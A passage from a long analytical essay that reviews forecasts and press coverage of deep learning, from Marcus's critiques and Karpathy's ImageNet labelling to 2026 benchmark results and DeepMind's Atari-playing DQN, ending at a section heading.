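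Marcus illustrated abstract relations with an invented word, *schmister*, meaning a sister aged over 10 and under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately say whether she has any, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. This was true of the image and game networks he discussed, but it became a poor description of deep learning once people could put instructions and examples into a language model's prompt. In 2022, Flamingo could pick up a new visual task from a few examples, although it had needed 1.8 billion captioned pictures and videos in training. Deep learning was still "data hungry", as Marcus put it, but mostly during training and much less when people used the trained model.

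He also had an older experiment, from 1997, in which he trained small networks to output whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one unit each for 8, 4, 2 and 1, and he trained the networks only on even numbers. They then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network would output 14. The unit for 1 had been off in every training example, so the network had learned to leave it off, whereas a person would have noticed the rule "copy the input".

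Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. A language model of 2026 can copy an odd number, but it has seen millions of them, so that is a different experiment. The same small network, trained the same way, would presumably still answer 14. The result stands, but it was a weaker guide to future systems than Marcus thought, because developers trained them on so much text that far fewer questions fell outside it.

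His third complaint was about inference. He argued that machines that could not distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" could hardly work out who was going where. He cited an experiment in which researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages given to sixteen reading programs. In one case the sentence was about a fictional quarterback named after Google's Jeff Dean. Average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent. He also listed questions that need only common sense, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the pin. As far as he knew, "nobody has even tried to tackle this sort of thing with deep learning". He wrote that "no training set will tell us" how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

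A large enough training set proved sufficient, and any leading chatbot in 2026 can give sensible advice about the bicycle. In a 2016 talk, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus explained that sentences paired with their meanings are expensive because a linguist has to write the meanings, and that nobody had a database with enough of them. He was correct, but next-word prediction doesn't require such pairs. Marcus and Karpathy both identified the knowledge that machines lacked, but they made much the same mistake in assuming that someone would have to supply it in a special form.

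In 2014 Marcus also proposed that a program should watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it, such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considered having someone killed. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten later argued about whether machines had met this challenge. One said that any leading language model could answer from a transcript. Another said that YouTube now has a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, though he could give no figures for its accuracy. Films with little speech would be harder. The challenge had no pass mark, so both sides can still argue their case.

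### Proofs and guesses in 2026

An open mathematical problem is a much better test of logic than a famous photograph, because nobody can have memorized its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and described it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models found the proof on 18 October. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules.

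In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching but not under smooth stretching. The proof depends on keeping these two kinds of sameness apart through a long argument, whereas Marcus's 1997 networks could not learn that a number is the same as itself.

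These results refute the claim that systems built around deep learning cannot reason logically, and they show mastery of at least some very abstract relations. They provide almost no evidence about causal relationships, which don't occur in pure mathematics. They also don't address Marcus's objection that deep learning presumes a stable world, because the rules of proof are at least as fixed as those of Go, his example of such a world. For an unstable world, he cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

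Marcus still has a case on trust. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often each one guesses when it does not know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so a model that knew 70 answers out of 100 and guessed at that rate on the others would give about 18 confident wrong answers and decline 12 times. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

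In the same autumn, one OpenAI model settled a famous conjecture while another, sold to the public, guessed more than half the time when it lacked the answer. These results are compatible because Lean can reject a bad proof, but nothing comparable catches a bad guess before it reaches the reader. Taking the proofs as evidence that chatbots had become trustworthy would be the kind of error Marcus had warned about.

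All four models use deep learning, yet their rates range from 4 to 59 per cent, which also fits poorly with his argument. Deep learning therefore does not fix how often a system makes up an answer, and training and design choices clearly matter a great deal. However, a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer more often, without getting more answers right.

### Whether deep learning did it alone

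In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that "deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. In his 2022 essay, the technique he most wanted to add was the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. His best recent example was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one.

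Many of the strongest later systems do have additions that let them search through possibilities, run code, look things up and check their work with other software. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) counted such additions in his favour. He pointed to AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning, and to retrieval, which lets a language model consult documents. He concluded that "LLMs on their own" were not the answer, as he had been arguing.

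This defence deserves more credit than it usually gets. Lean is a symbolic program in his sense. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 also support his case, since according to Understanding AI, developers built them through reinforcement learning, by judging whether a model had reached the right answer, rather than through more text prediction. Someone who said in 2022 that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough by itself was wrong, or at least has not been proved right.

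But reinforcement learning cannot count as an outside addition. In 2018 Marcus used the failures of DeepMind's Atari player, which combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, as evidence against deep learning. If those failures counted against deep learning, the successes of later systems that combine the two have to count in its favor. Marcus has a stronger case for counting search and software tools as outside additions, although he defines symbol manipulation so broadly that it includes nearly all the world's software, and even a chatbot that uses a calculator would be a hybrid. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture was entered into Lean, a symbolic program, the day after the models found it, so Lean seems to have confirmed the reasoning, not done it.

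Critics answer more generally that a forecast that fits every outcome predicts very little. Marcus could take a plain network's failure as evidence that deep learning had hit its limits, and the success of a network with tools as evidence that it needed them. Both conclusions may be true, but neither would have helped an investor or a student in 2018 guess what machines would be doing in 2026. To help them, Marcus would have had to say which tasks a network with ordinary tools would still fail at by a given date.

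He came closest in the Nautilus essay of March 2022, where he wrote that scaling was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". One of the errors he cited was a network labelling an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper with the word "iPod" on it. Seven weeks later DeepMind announced its Flamingo model. *Flamingo* (Alayrac et al., 2022) includes an example in which the model describes an apple with a sticker on it and reads the word correctly. One example picked by the developers doesn't prove that this class of error had gone, but it shows how quickly a specific failure could stop being a good argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ridiculed the essay when the company released its image generator DALL-E 2 that April.

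The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the opposite forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). He recalled that GPT-3 had disappointed many readers because it was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor but scored only moderately better. He thought that two more years of results had confirmed his view that scaling would keep working. GPT-4 followed within a year. Gwern's forecast proved more accurate, though later progress came from reinforcement learning as well as size.

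### How each of them updated

In 2024 Marcus graded about twenty statements from his own Nautilus essay. He marked most of them "still true" or "pending" and none of them wrong. Some were safe claims, such as the remark that few fields had seen more hype, and one fairly criticized Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Marcus conceded that there had been "obvious and immense progress" and said he would soften the title slightly, but he judged the essay "right on the money" overall. An independent grader would probably have marked at least the suggestion of diminishing returns wrong, given what GPT-4 could do by then.

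In the 2016 talk, Marcus said that if personal systems were only "a little better" in ten years and people still couldn't trust them, the public might give up on AI again. People still have good reason to check what a chatbot tells them, but the systems became far more than a little better, and the public had not given up on AI by December 2026. Marcus had treated usefulness and trustworthiness as if they would arrive together, but for many purposes people accepted systems that were useful without being trustworthy.

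Karpathy, who went on to work at OpenAI and to lead the neural-network team for Tesla's Autopilot, changed his mind more visibly. In 2012 he had thought that a machine would need something like our years of experience in the world. In October 2025 he wrote, in a passage quoted by Lei Hua, that research on language models was "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals, and that ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds. In a June 2026 comment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reproduced by Willison, he wrote that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap".

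He was still not optimistic about timing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, also from October 2025, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He objected to companies calling 2025 the year of agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. Unlike "really, really far away", this forecast has a rough date, so readers can check it in 2035.

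## Claims that machines matched people at recognising images, 2014–2015

In 2012 Karpathy thought machines were a very long way from understanding a photograph. In 2014 he labelled 1,500 ImageNet test pictures himself and had a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent, the figure companies used to claim human-level vision. Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 per cent in February 2015.

The score was real, but some reporters took it to mean that machines could see as well as people, which was false in 2015 and is still not quite true in December 2026.

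### One man and 1,500 pictures

The first headline claiming that a machine had beaten people came out in July 2014, before Karpathy's test. The Register's *Microsoft's new 'Adam' AI trounces Google ... and beats HUMANS* (2014) reported that a Microsoft system had correctly sorted 29.8 per cent of pictures into about 22,000 categories, against 15.8 per cent for Google's cat network and around 20 per cent for "a typical human". The article gives no source for the human figure. Even an accurate figure would mostly have measured vocabulary, because ImageNet has separate categories for beading planes, block planes, chamfer planes and about a dozen other kinds of woodworking plane, as Michael Nielsen points out in *Recent progress in image recognition*, a textbook section on LibreTexts.

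Russakovsky and colleagues wanted a better estimate of the human error rate for their 2014 retrospective on the ImageNet contest. Karpathy, a co-author, found it hard to get. In a blog post that Nielsen quotes, he recalls considering paying people online to label images, then considering undergraduates, and then holding a labelling party for the experts in his laboratory. He also used GoogLeNet, the contest's 2014 winner, to cut the choice from 1,000 categories to about 100, but people still had error rates of up to 13 to 15 per cent.

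So he labelled the pictures himself, practising on 500 and then doing 1,500 from the test set. For each one he picked five categories from a long list that showed 13 example photographs per category. He averaged about one picture a minute, or some 25 hours in all, though a dog or a bird could take him several minutes. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same pictures was 6.8 per cent. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 per cent, against GoogLeNet's 5.8. About half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

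Karpathy writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet". The organisers also went through the mistakes, about 102 by GoogLeNet and 76 by him, and looked for causes:

| Cause of the mistake | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Many objects in the picture | 24% | 16% |
| Object very small or thin | 21% | none |
| Photo filter distorting the colours | 13% | none |
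| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract form | 6% | none |
| Similar breeds or species | 7% | 37% |
| Forgetting that the category existed | – | 24% |
| Too few example photographs | – | 5% |

Three fifths of Karpathy's mistakes came from forgetting a category or from not knowing the breed or species of something he could see clearly. GoogLeNet's mistakes came more from missing objects, such as the sunglasses on a person's face or a quill in someone's hand. They shared only 30 mistakes across the 1,500 pictures. Their abilities were therefore very different, although their error rates differed by less than two points.

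The organisers forecast that people would soon beat the best programs "only by use of significant effort, expertise, and time". This was a good forecast, but it slightly overestimated people, because a program outperformed Karpathy five months later even though he had used all three.

### How Microsoft got below 5.1

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, made two main changes to the standard recipe. Where AlexNet's units turn negative sums into zero, Microsoft's multiply them by a number *a*, which the network learns along with its weights:

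f(*x*) = *x* if *x* > 0, and *ax* otherwise

In a trial with 14 layers, this lowered the top-5 error from 13.34 to 12.75 per cent.

The team also changed how it set the random weights a network starts with. Units that discard negative sums roughly halve the signal's strength at each layer, so very little gets through a deep network. To compensate, the team drew the weights with a variance of 2/*n* instead of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of connections into a unit. A 30-layer network that stalled completely with the older method was then able to learn.

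The best single network had an error rate of 5.71 per cent, and six networks combined had a rate of 4.94 per cent. The combined rate was 0.16 points lower than Karpathy's, a difference of two to three pictures in the 1,500 he labelled. Because he labelled only a sample, his error rate on the full test could plausibly have been anywhere between 4.0 and 6.2 per cent. The organisers also estimated that about five of the 1,500 official labels were wrong. The evidence in February 2015 therefore supported calling the result a draw.

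The date at which machines reached "human level" also depends on which human one picks:

| Human reference | Top-5 error | First system below it |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 contest winner, 11.7% |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | Microsoft, February 2015, 4.94% |
| Either annotator right (204 shared pictures) | 2.4% | 2017 contest winner, 2.25% |

The last row overstates how well people did, because nobody could know in advance which annotator to believe, and the first and last rows are based on small samples. Still, the year in which machines matched people shifts by four years depending on which person they are compared with.

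### "Check that one off the list, too"

The Microsoft researchers cautioned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their own network had an error rate of 49 per cent on letter openers. The company's announcement was bolder. In *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel wrote that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects. But he repeated the caveat, and quoted the team's Jian Sun explaining that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, while computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

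Most of the coverage kept the caveat. VentureBeat wrote that the system beat people "by one metric" and quoted the caveat nearly in full. Engadget (2015) said the technology might have trumped humanity "to a degree". This was much better than the reporting on Google's cats, probably because the researchers had stated the caveat plainly in the paper. By contrast, Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, opened by calling image recognition the next hurdle after chess, poker and the quiz show Jeopardy, and wrote, "Check that one off the list, too." He correctly expected a stream of similar claims that year. Google had already announced a slightly lower error than Microsoft's, five days after Microsoft's announcement.

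Johnson's opening was wrong about how far the result extended. Nielsen explained why at around the same time. He called the results astonishing but thought it misleading to speak of better-than-human vision, because pictures collected from the web may not resemble those in real applications and the five-guess rule is artificial.

In December 2015 the same Microsoft team won the contest with a 152-layer network. Its error was 3.57 per cent, clearly below Karpathy's even allowing for the size of his sample. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) wrongly gives this network as the first to beat the human figure. In February 2015 the team had reported no benefit from extreme depth, and its 30-layer network had done worse than its 14-layer one. The team solved this problem by letting the input of each small group of layers pass through unchanged, so that the group only had to learn a correction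 to it.

Microsoft said that computers were getting very good at "very narrow tasks", not smarter than people in general. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, went further in TechRadar's *How Microsoft beat Google at understanding images with machine learning*. He expected networks with thousands of layers to be highly accurate for speech, for understanding text, and "really for anything!" He was largely right about speech and text, and the transformer, like Microsoft's network, adds a layer's input to its output. But he was wrong about the thousands of layers, since GPT-3, for instance, had 96.

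### Captions, and a baby in a boy's mouth

In November 2014, between Karpathy's test and Microsoft's paper, groups at Google and Stanford separately announced programs that described a whole picture in a sentence. A convolutional network reduced the picture to a list of numbers. A recurrent network then chose each word of the caption based on those numbers and the words before it. According to Abate (2014), writing for Stanford, the university's system learned objects from ImageNet and scenes from tens of thousands of pictures with descriptions such as "girl rides on horse in field".

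Fei-Fei Li, who led the Stanford work, rightly called it "an important milestone". Her forecast that people would soon use such programs to search photo archives was also sound. Within three months Microsoft was advertising a simpler version that let OneDrive users search their photos for "dogs" or "whiteboard".

Three press articles went further, and all three were wrong about the programs of 2014. Tyson's *Google announces advanced image recognition software* (2014) repeated a claim of "near-human levels of understanding". The Indian newspaper Business Standard headed its story *A software that reads images as humans do*, and WORLD's *Words and actions* suggested that computers might describe reality as well as people, or better.

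Some laboratories had put demonstrations online, so anybody with a web browser could check such claims. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI* observed in early 2015 that every caption on the front page of Stanford's project was correct, but that many in the larger set of examples behind it were wrong. A program from Toronto captioned one photograph "a young boy has a baby in his mouth".

Someone also set up a Twitter account that ran captioning software on news photographs. MetaFilter users collected the results in *"a picture of a person walking through the sky", and other errors* (2015). The software mistook ice for sheep and described a fireball as three construction workers "working on one another". When one user tried his own pictures, it correctly described sausages on a grill but reported two dogs beside a flowerpot when there was only one dog. News photographs were a hard test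 because they look little like the everyday scenes usually used to train such systems. A commenter called cortex gave perhaps the best short assessment of these systems, writing that they did "a pretty good job at some basics" but fell far short of a human mind.

FastML was harsher. It accused the laboratories of cherry-picking, said the technology understood neither numbers nor colours, and compared it to monkeys typing at random. The complaint about cherry-picking was fair, and counting is still a weakness in 2026. The comparison to monkeys was mistaken, because a program typing at random would not describe sausages correctly. Researchers also went on to enlarge the same basic design, a vision network feeding a language network, until it could handle pictures like the one of Obama's foot on the scale.

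### Pictures made to fool a network

Researchers had stronger evidence than funny captions that networks did not recognise images as people do. The earliest came from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which Nielsen's section on LibreTexts describes. Szegedy's group kept a trained network's weights fixed and looked for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make the network mislabel the picture. Using a network based on AlexNet's code, they found such a change for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures looked the same to a person.

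Nielsen called this disturbing but "not quite as bad" as it sounds, because such pictures almost never arise by accident. He was right about uses like a photo album, but his point is less reassuring where somebody has a reason to cheat, such as to get a banned picture past a filter. Simpler image classifiers turned out to have the same weakness, so it was a poor argument against deep networks in particular.

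In December 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made pictures that meant nothing to people but that networks labelled with confidence. Their program, modelled on evolution, made random changes to a set of images, kept those that raised the network's confidence in some category, and repeated this thousands of times. The network labelled some of the resulting patterns and static with more than 99 per cent confidence. For the patterned images, the median confidence across ImageNet's categories was about 88 per cent. The network had to divide its confidence among 1,000 categories and had no option for "none of these". When the researchers added a category for such images and retrained the network, the median confidence for new images made to fool it was only about 12 per cent. High confidence therefore meant only that a picture resembled one category more than the other 999.

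In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues published a test in which they repeatedly cropped ten photographs of objects or lowered their resolution, and showed the pieces to more than 14,000 people online. They were looking for the smallest pieces that most people could still recognise. A barely noticeable reduction to one of these minimal pieces cut the share of people who recognised the object by about 71 percentage points on average. For the computer models of the time, the drop was about 14 points. The models were also worse than people at recognising the minimal pieces.

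Ullman's group concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked. This may be right, but the comparison was uneven because the group had used people's answers to choose the image pieces. In 2021 Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's own answers, and the network's recognition then dropped sharply too. Ullman's experiment gives stronger support to the claim that people could recognise smaller fragments than to the claim that only people depend on precise details.

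The ImageNet score stands, but these studies show that a network could achieve it without seeing as people do, so commentators were not justified in inferring human-like vision from the score. Some sceptics made the opposite error and took the failures as a sign that the method was nearly exhausted. In the Science feature of October 2014, Bohannon (2014) reported that researchers were already "looking beyond deep learning for the next big advance". He quoted Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who said there was "a long way to go" before machines saw as well as people, and pointed out that a child can learn an object from a couple of examples. Poggio was right about the state of machine vision in 2014, but the next big advances in vision came from deep learning, including the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.

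### Easy questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

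C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83 per cent but a score of only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so one slip costs a great deal.

| Model | Single try, all questions | Whole family right, maths and symbols | Whole family right, vision |
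|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose by 42 points on maths and symbols and by 3 on vision.

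The AI model that assigned the causes behind the 73 per cent figure was among the models tested, although a second model arrived at 72 per cent. More than half of the questions included a picture, and the researchers had picked questions that models often get wrong, so the figure does not describe mistakes in everyday use. Other tests gave similar results, however. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out spatial arrangements from pictures, also found that misperceiving the picture was the most common error. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

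People and models still make different mistakes, as Karpathy and GoogLeNet did. Across all the candidate questions for the exam, people did best on vision and worst on maths and symbols, while the models did the reverse. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

Individual people's answers to the original questions were right 90.8 per cent of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on all the questions. A writer looking for a headline could therefore report that the model beats humans at questions chosen because humans find them easy. But in one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the models had hardly any trouble with the other three.

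## DeepMind's Atari player, 2013–2015

The networks that sorted photographs learned from labels. In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small company, put a paper online about a network that instead learned from the score as it played Atari video games. Google bought the company the next month. In February 2015 the journal Nature published a larger version of the experiment, and newspapers around the world covered it.

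DeepMind's results were real, and its researchers were open about the program's main weaknesses. Reporters often miscounted the program's wins or mistook 49 separate players, one for each game, for a single player. The founders' forecasts about cars and travel bookings went well beyond the evidence.

### From the screen to the joystick

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called their system a deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels and passes the last four pictures to a convolutional network, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. The network has one output for each joystick action the game allows, between 4 and 18. Each output estimates the action's *Q-value*, the number of points the program will collect from now on if it takes that action and plays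 as well as possible afterwards. At first the program chooses every action at random. By the millionth frame, it does so only one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Nobody can tell the network the correct Q-values, so training makes the network's estimates agree with one another. It reduces this quantity:

( *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*) )²

Here *s* is the situation on the screen, *a* the action, *r* the reward that follows and *s*′ the next situation. The maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. The estimate before a move should equal the points the move earns plus the discounted estimate for the best move after it. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 5 points, the move earns 1, and the estimate for the best next move is 6. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1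 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, so training raises the estimate of 5 a little. Over many games, the estimates also rise for earlier moves that lead to points.

In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon in a similar way and become better than the best human players. Attempts to repeat this with chess and Go went badly, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could *diverge*, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit.

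DeepMind's main remedy was *experience replay*, which Long-Ji Lin had used for robots in 1993. The program stores its last million steps and trains on random samples of them, so it can learn from each step many times and avoids training on a run of nearly identical screens. Replay also weakens a feedback loop between the network's choices and its training data. If the network currently rates moving left highest, almost all its new data comes from the left of the screen, and if it switches to moving right, the data switches too. Mixing in older steps makes these shifts more gradual.

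Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance deteriorated severely without replay. In one of the Nature paper's tests, on the brick-breaking game Breakout, the score fell from 317 to 10. Kumaran and Hassabis also compare replay to the way a brain structure called the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences. The neuroscientist Christof Koch took up the comparison in Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* and called the method "selective memory replay". But the program drew its samples uniformly at random, and the 2013 paper listed this lack of selection as a limitation.

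### Seven games, then 49

The first paper covered seven games. The last column below applies a scale that DeepMind introduced in 2015, on which random play scores 0 and the human player scores 100:

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
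| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games. Mnih and colleagues described its performance on Beam Rider as "close to human performance", which is generous for a score of 53 on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 100. They used the same network design and settings for every game, except that they changed the frame rate for Space Invaders. The program normally processed every fourth frame and missed the game's blinking lasers at that interval, so the team switched to every third.

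For the Nature paper, DeepMind tested its program on 49 games. Choi reported in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* that the program trained for about two weeks per game on a desktop computer with a single graphics chip. It beat earlier learning programs on 43 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on 29.

FastML fairly questioned why DeepMind had set the threshold at 75 per cent of the professional's score, pointing out that at 100 per cent the program fell short on more than half the games. International Business Times correctly reported that DQN beat the professional on 23 of the 49. Borenstein (2015), in *HAL wins*, an Associated Press story, wrongly said it did better than humans on 29. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, made the same mistake for Nature's own news service, writing that the program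 could beat a professional in more than half the games.

FastML also noticed that on four of DQN's six best games, a simple linear method had already done much better than the human tester. Some of the largest margins therefore reflected the choice of game, or a weak human score, as much as deep learning. Borenstein reported that DQN was 26 times better than the tester at video pinball. DQN scored 42,684 points, about two and a half times the tester's 17,298. The reported ratio is about ten times larger because it compares how far each beat random play, which scored 16,257, and the tester had barely beaten it.

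The full headline of the AP story was "HAL wins: Computer program bests humans at 'Space Invaders'". DQN averaged 1,976 points against the human tester's 1,652, but the expert in DeepMind's 2013 paper had scored 3,690. The playing conditions differed, so the two human scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the human score behind the headline came from one person, as it had when Karpathy labelled ImageNet pictures, and a different player might have beaten DQN.

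### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, while the tester scored 4,367. The player controls an explorer in an underground temple and has to climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. A wrong step on the way usually kills the explorer.

DQN explored by pressing buttons at random. If the route took ten particular moves in a row, each chosen from 18 possible actions, a random player would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real route is much longer, though a player can make some errors and still complete it. Without any points, the reward *r* in the formula is always zero. A network that values every action at zero then satisfies the formula, so more training on the same experience could not have helped.

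DQN also did badly on Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare (2.5 on DeepMind's scale), and on Ms. Pac-Man (13). Volodymyr Mnih told reporters that random button-pressing fails when a game needs more sophisticated exploration or long-term planning. This correctly explained the failure on Montezuma's Revenge. The Guardian's *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently* mostly blamed a lack of memory, which was partly right. TheJournal.ie wrongly concluded that DQN could not learn from its mistakes because it saw only the last fifteenth of a second. The program could learn from a mistake made hours earlier, because replay kept a record of it, but it could not use that record to choose its next move during a game.

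### Little notice, then a large purchase

In December 2013 the paper drew some attention from enthusiasts but little from the general press. KentuckyFC, in *Neural Net Learns Breakout By Watching It On Screen, Then Beats Humans*, described it accurately for the technology site Slashdot, including the program's failures at Space Invaders and two other games. Readers left 138 comments, many joking about killer robots. One reader denied that the program was an advance, because video games had always had computer opponents. Another explained that such opponents follow rules written for one game and often have access to its inner workings, and the first reader conceded.

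A more serious commenter expected the training needed to grow exponentially with the number of things a player has to handle, so that a complicated game might take "centuries of computer time". The prediction was wrong for most of the 49 games, which took two weeks of training each.

More than a year later, Mind Hacks' *Pwned by a self-learning AI* (2015) called the paper a "barely mentioned study" that might "herald a quiet revolution". But a Nature news passage reproduced by Genetic Literacy Project said the work had "generated a buzz" since 2013. Both were probably right, about different audiences. Mind Hacks was certainly right about the revolution, but it was wrong to say that combining the two kinds of learning would let a machine work out any environment by itself.

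Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in late January 2014 but would not explain it, as AFP reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Early reports put the price at $400 million or $500 million, and later ones gave the same two numbers in pounds or euros, so the highest figure was about twice the lowest.

Reporters had to guess why Google bought DeepMind. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quoted the news site Re/code, whose sources said that Google was largely buying talent and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself. Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) noted that DeepMind had about 50 employees and no commercial product, cited the Atari paper as evidence of its progress, and attributed the price to competition with Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook.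 Both explanations have held up well. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted the company as Google's ninth robotics-oriented acquisition in little over a year. The guess was understandable given the other eight, but DeepMind became important to Google for other work, above all its language models.

In a TED talk that March, transcribed by Digitalcast, Page showed a video of the system and said that the "same program" had learned all the games "with superhuman performance". The same program had learned them all, but its performance was superhuman on only three of the seven published games. Researchers at the University of Tartu, who were trying to replicate the system, described it more accurately that September in Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014). They called it a step towards general intelligence,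 though perhaps "a very small step", and explained that it could solve a much wider range of problems than its predecessors without specific hints.

### One program, 49 networks

DeepMind used one program, with the same code and settings, for all 49 games, but trained a new network from random weights for each game. This produced 49 networks, each trained to play one game, and the network that had mastered Pong was no use for Breakout.

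DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the system could not transfer what it learned from one situation to another, which even toddlers can do. Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, reported his remark for PBS, and Gibney explained that a system that had mastered one game was "no better at tackling the next". NBC News Clone, in *This AI Learned Atari Games Like Humans Do*, wrongly reported that the program could apply its knowledge in other games. The site adapts NBC's articles, so NBC may not have made the mistake.

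Most of the independent experts judged the result accurately. Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon was right to say that it "brings us closer to having general purpose agents", and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, was right to call the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning "a big deal". DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu went too far when he told Choi that the system could generalize to any problem involving a sequence of decisions, because DQN had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, which is such a problem.

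The neuroscientist Tim Behrens told The Guardian that DeepMind had got programs to "learn concepts" from rewards and punishments alone. That is doubtful. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious raised the paddle in Breakout slightly, and the score of a later DeepMind-style player fell sharply, though a person with the concept of a paddle would hardly notice the change.

Getting one network to play many games took longer. In 2017 DeepMind had a network learn tasks one after another while protecting the weights that mattered most for the earlier ones. The South China Morning Post's *Google's DeepMind makes artificial intelligence program that learns like a human* said that this overcame a major stumbling block, but a single network trained on ten Atari games still did worse than ten separate networks. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one set of weights to play Atari, caption pictures and control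 a robot arm. It was more general than DQN, but it learned mostly by imitating recordings of other programs, each specialised in one task, and had not discovered how to play the games for itself.

### How later programs reached the key

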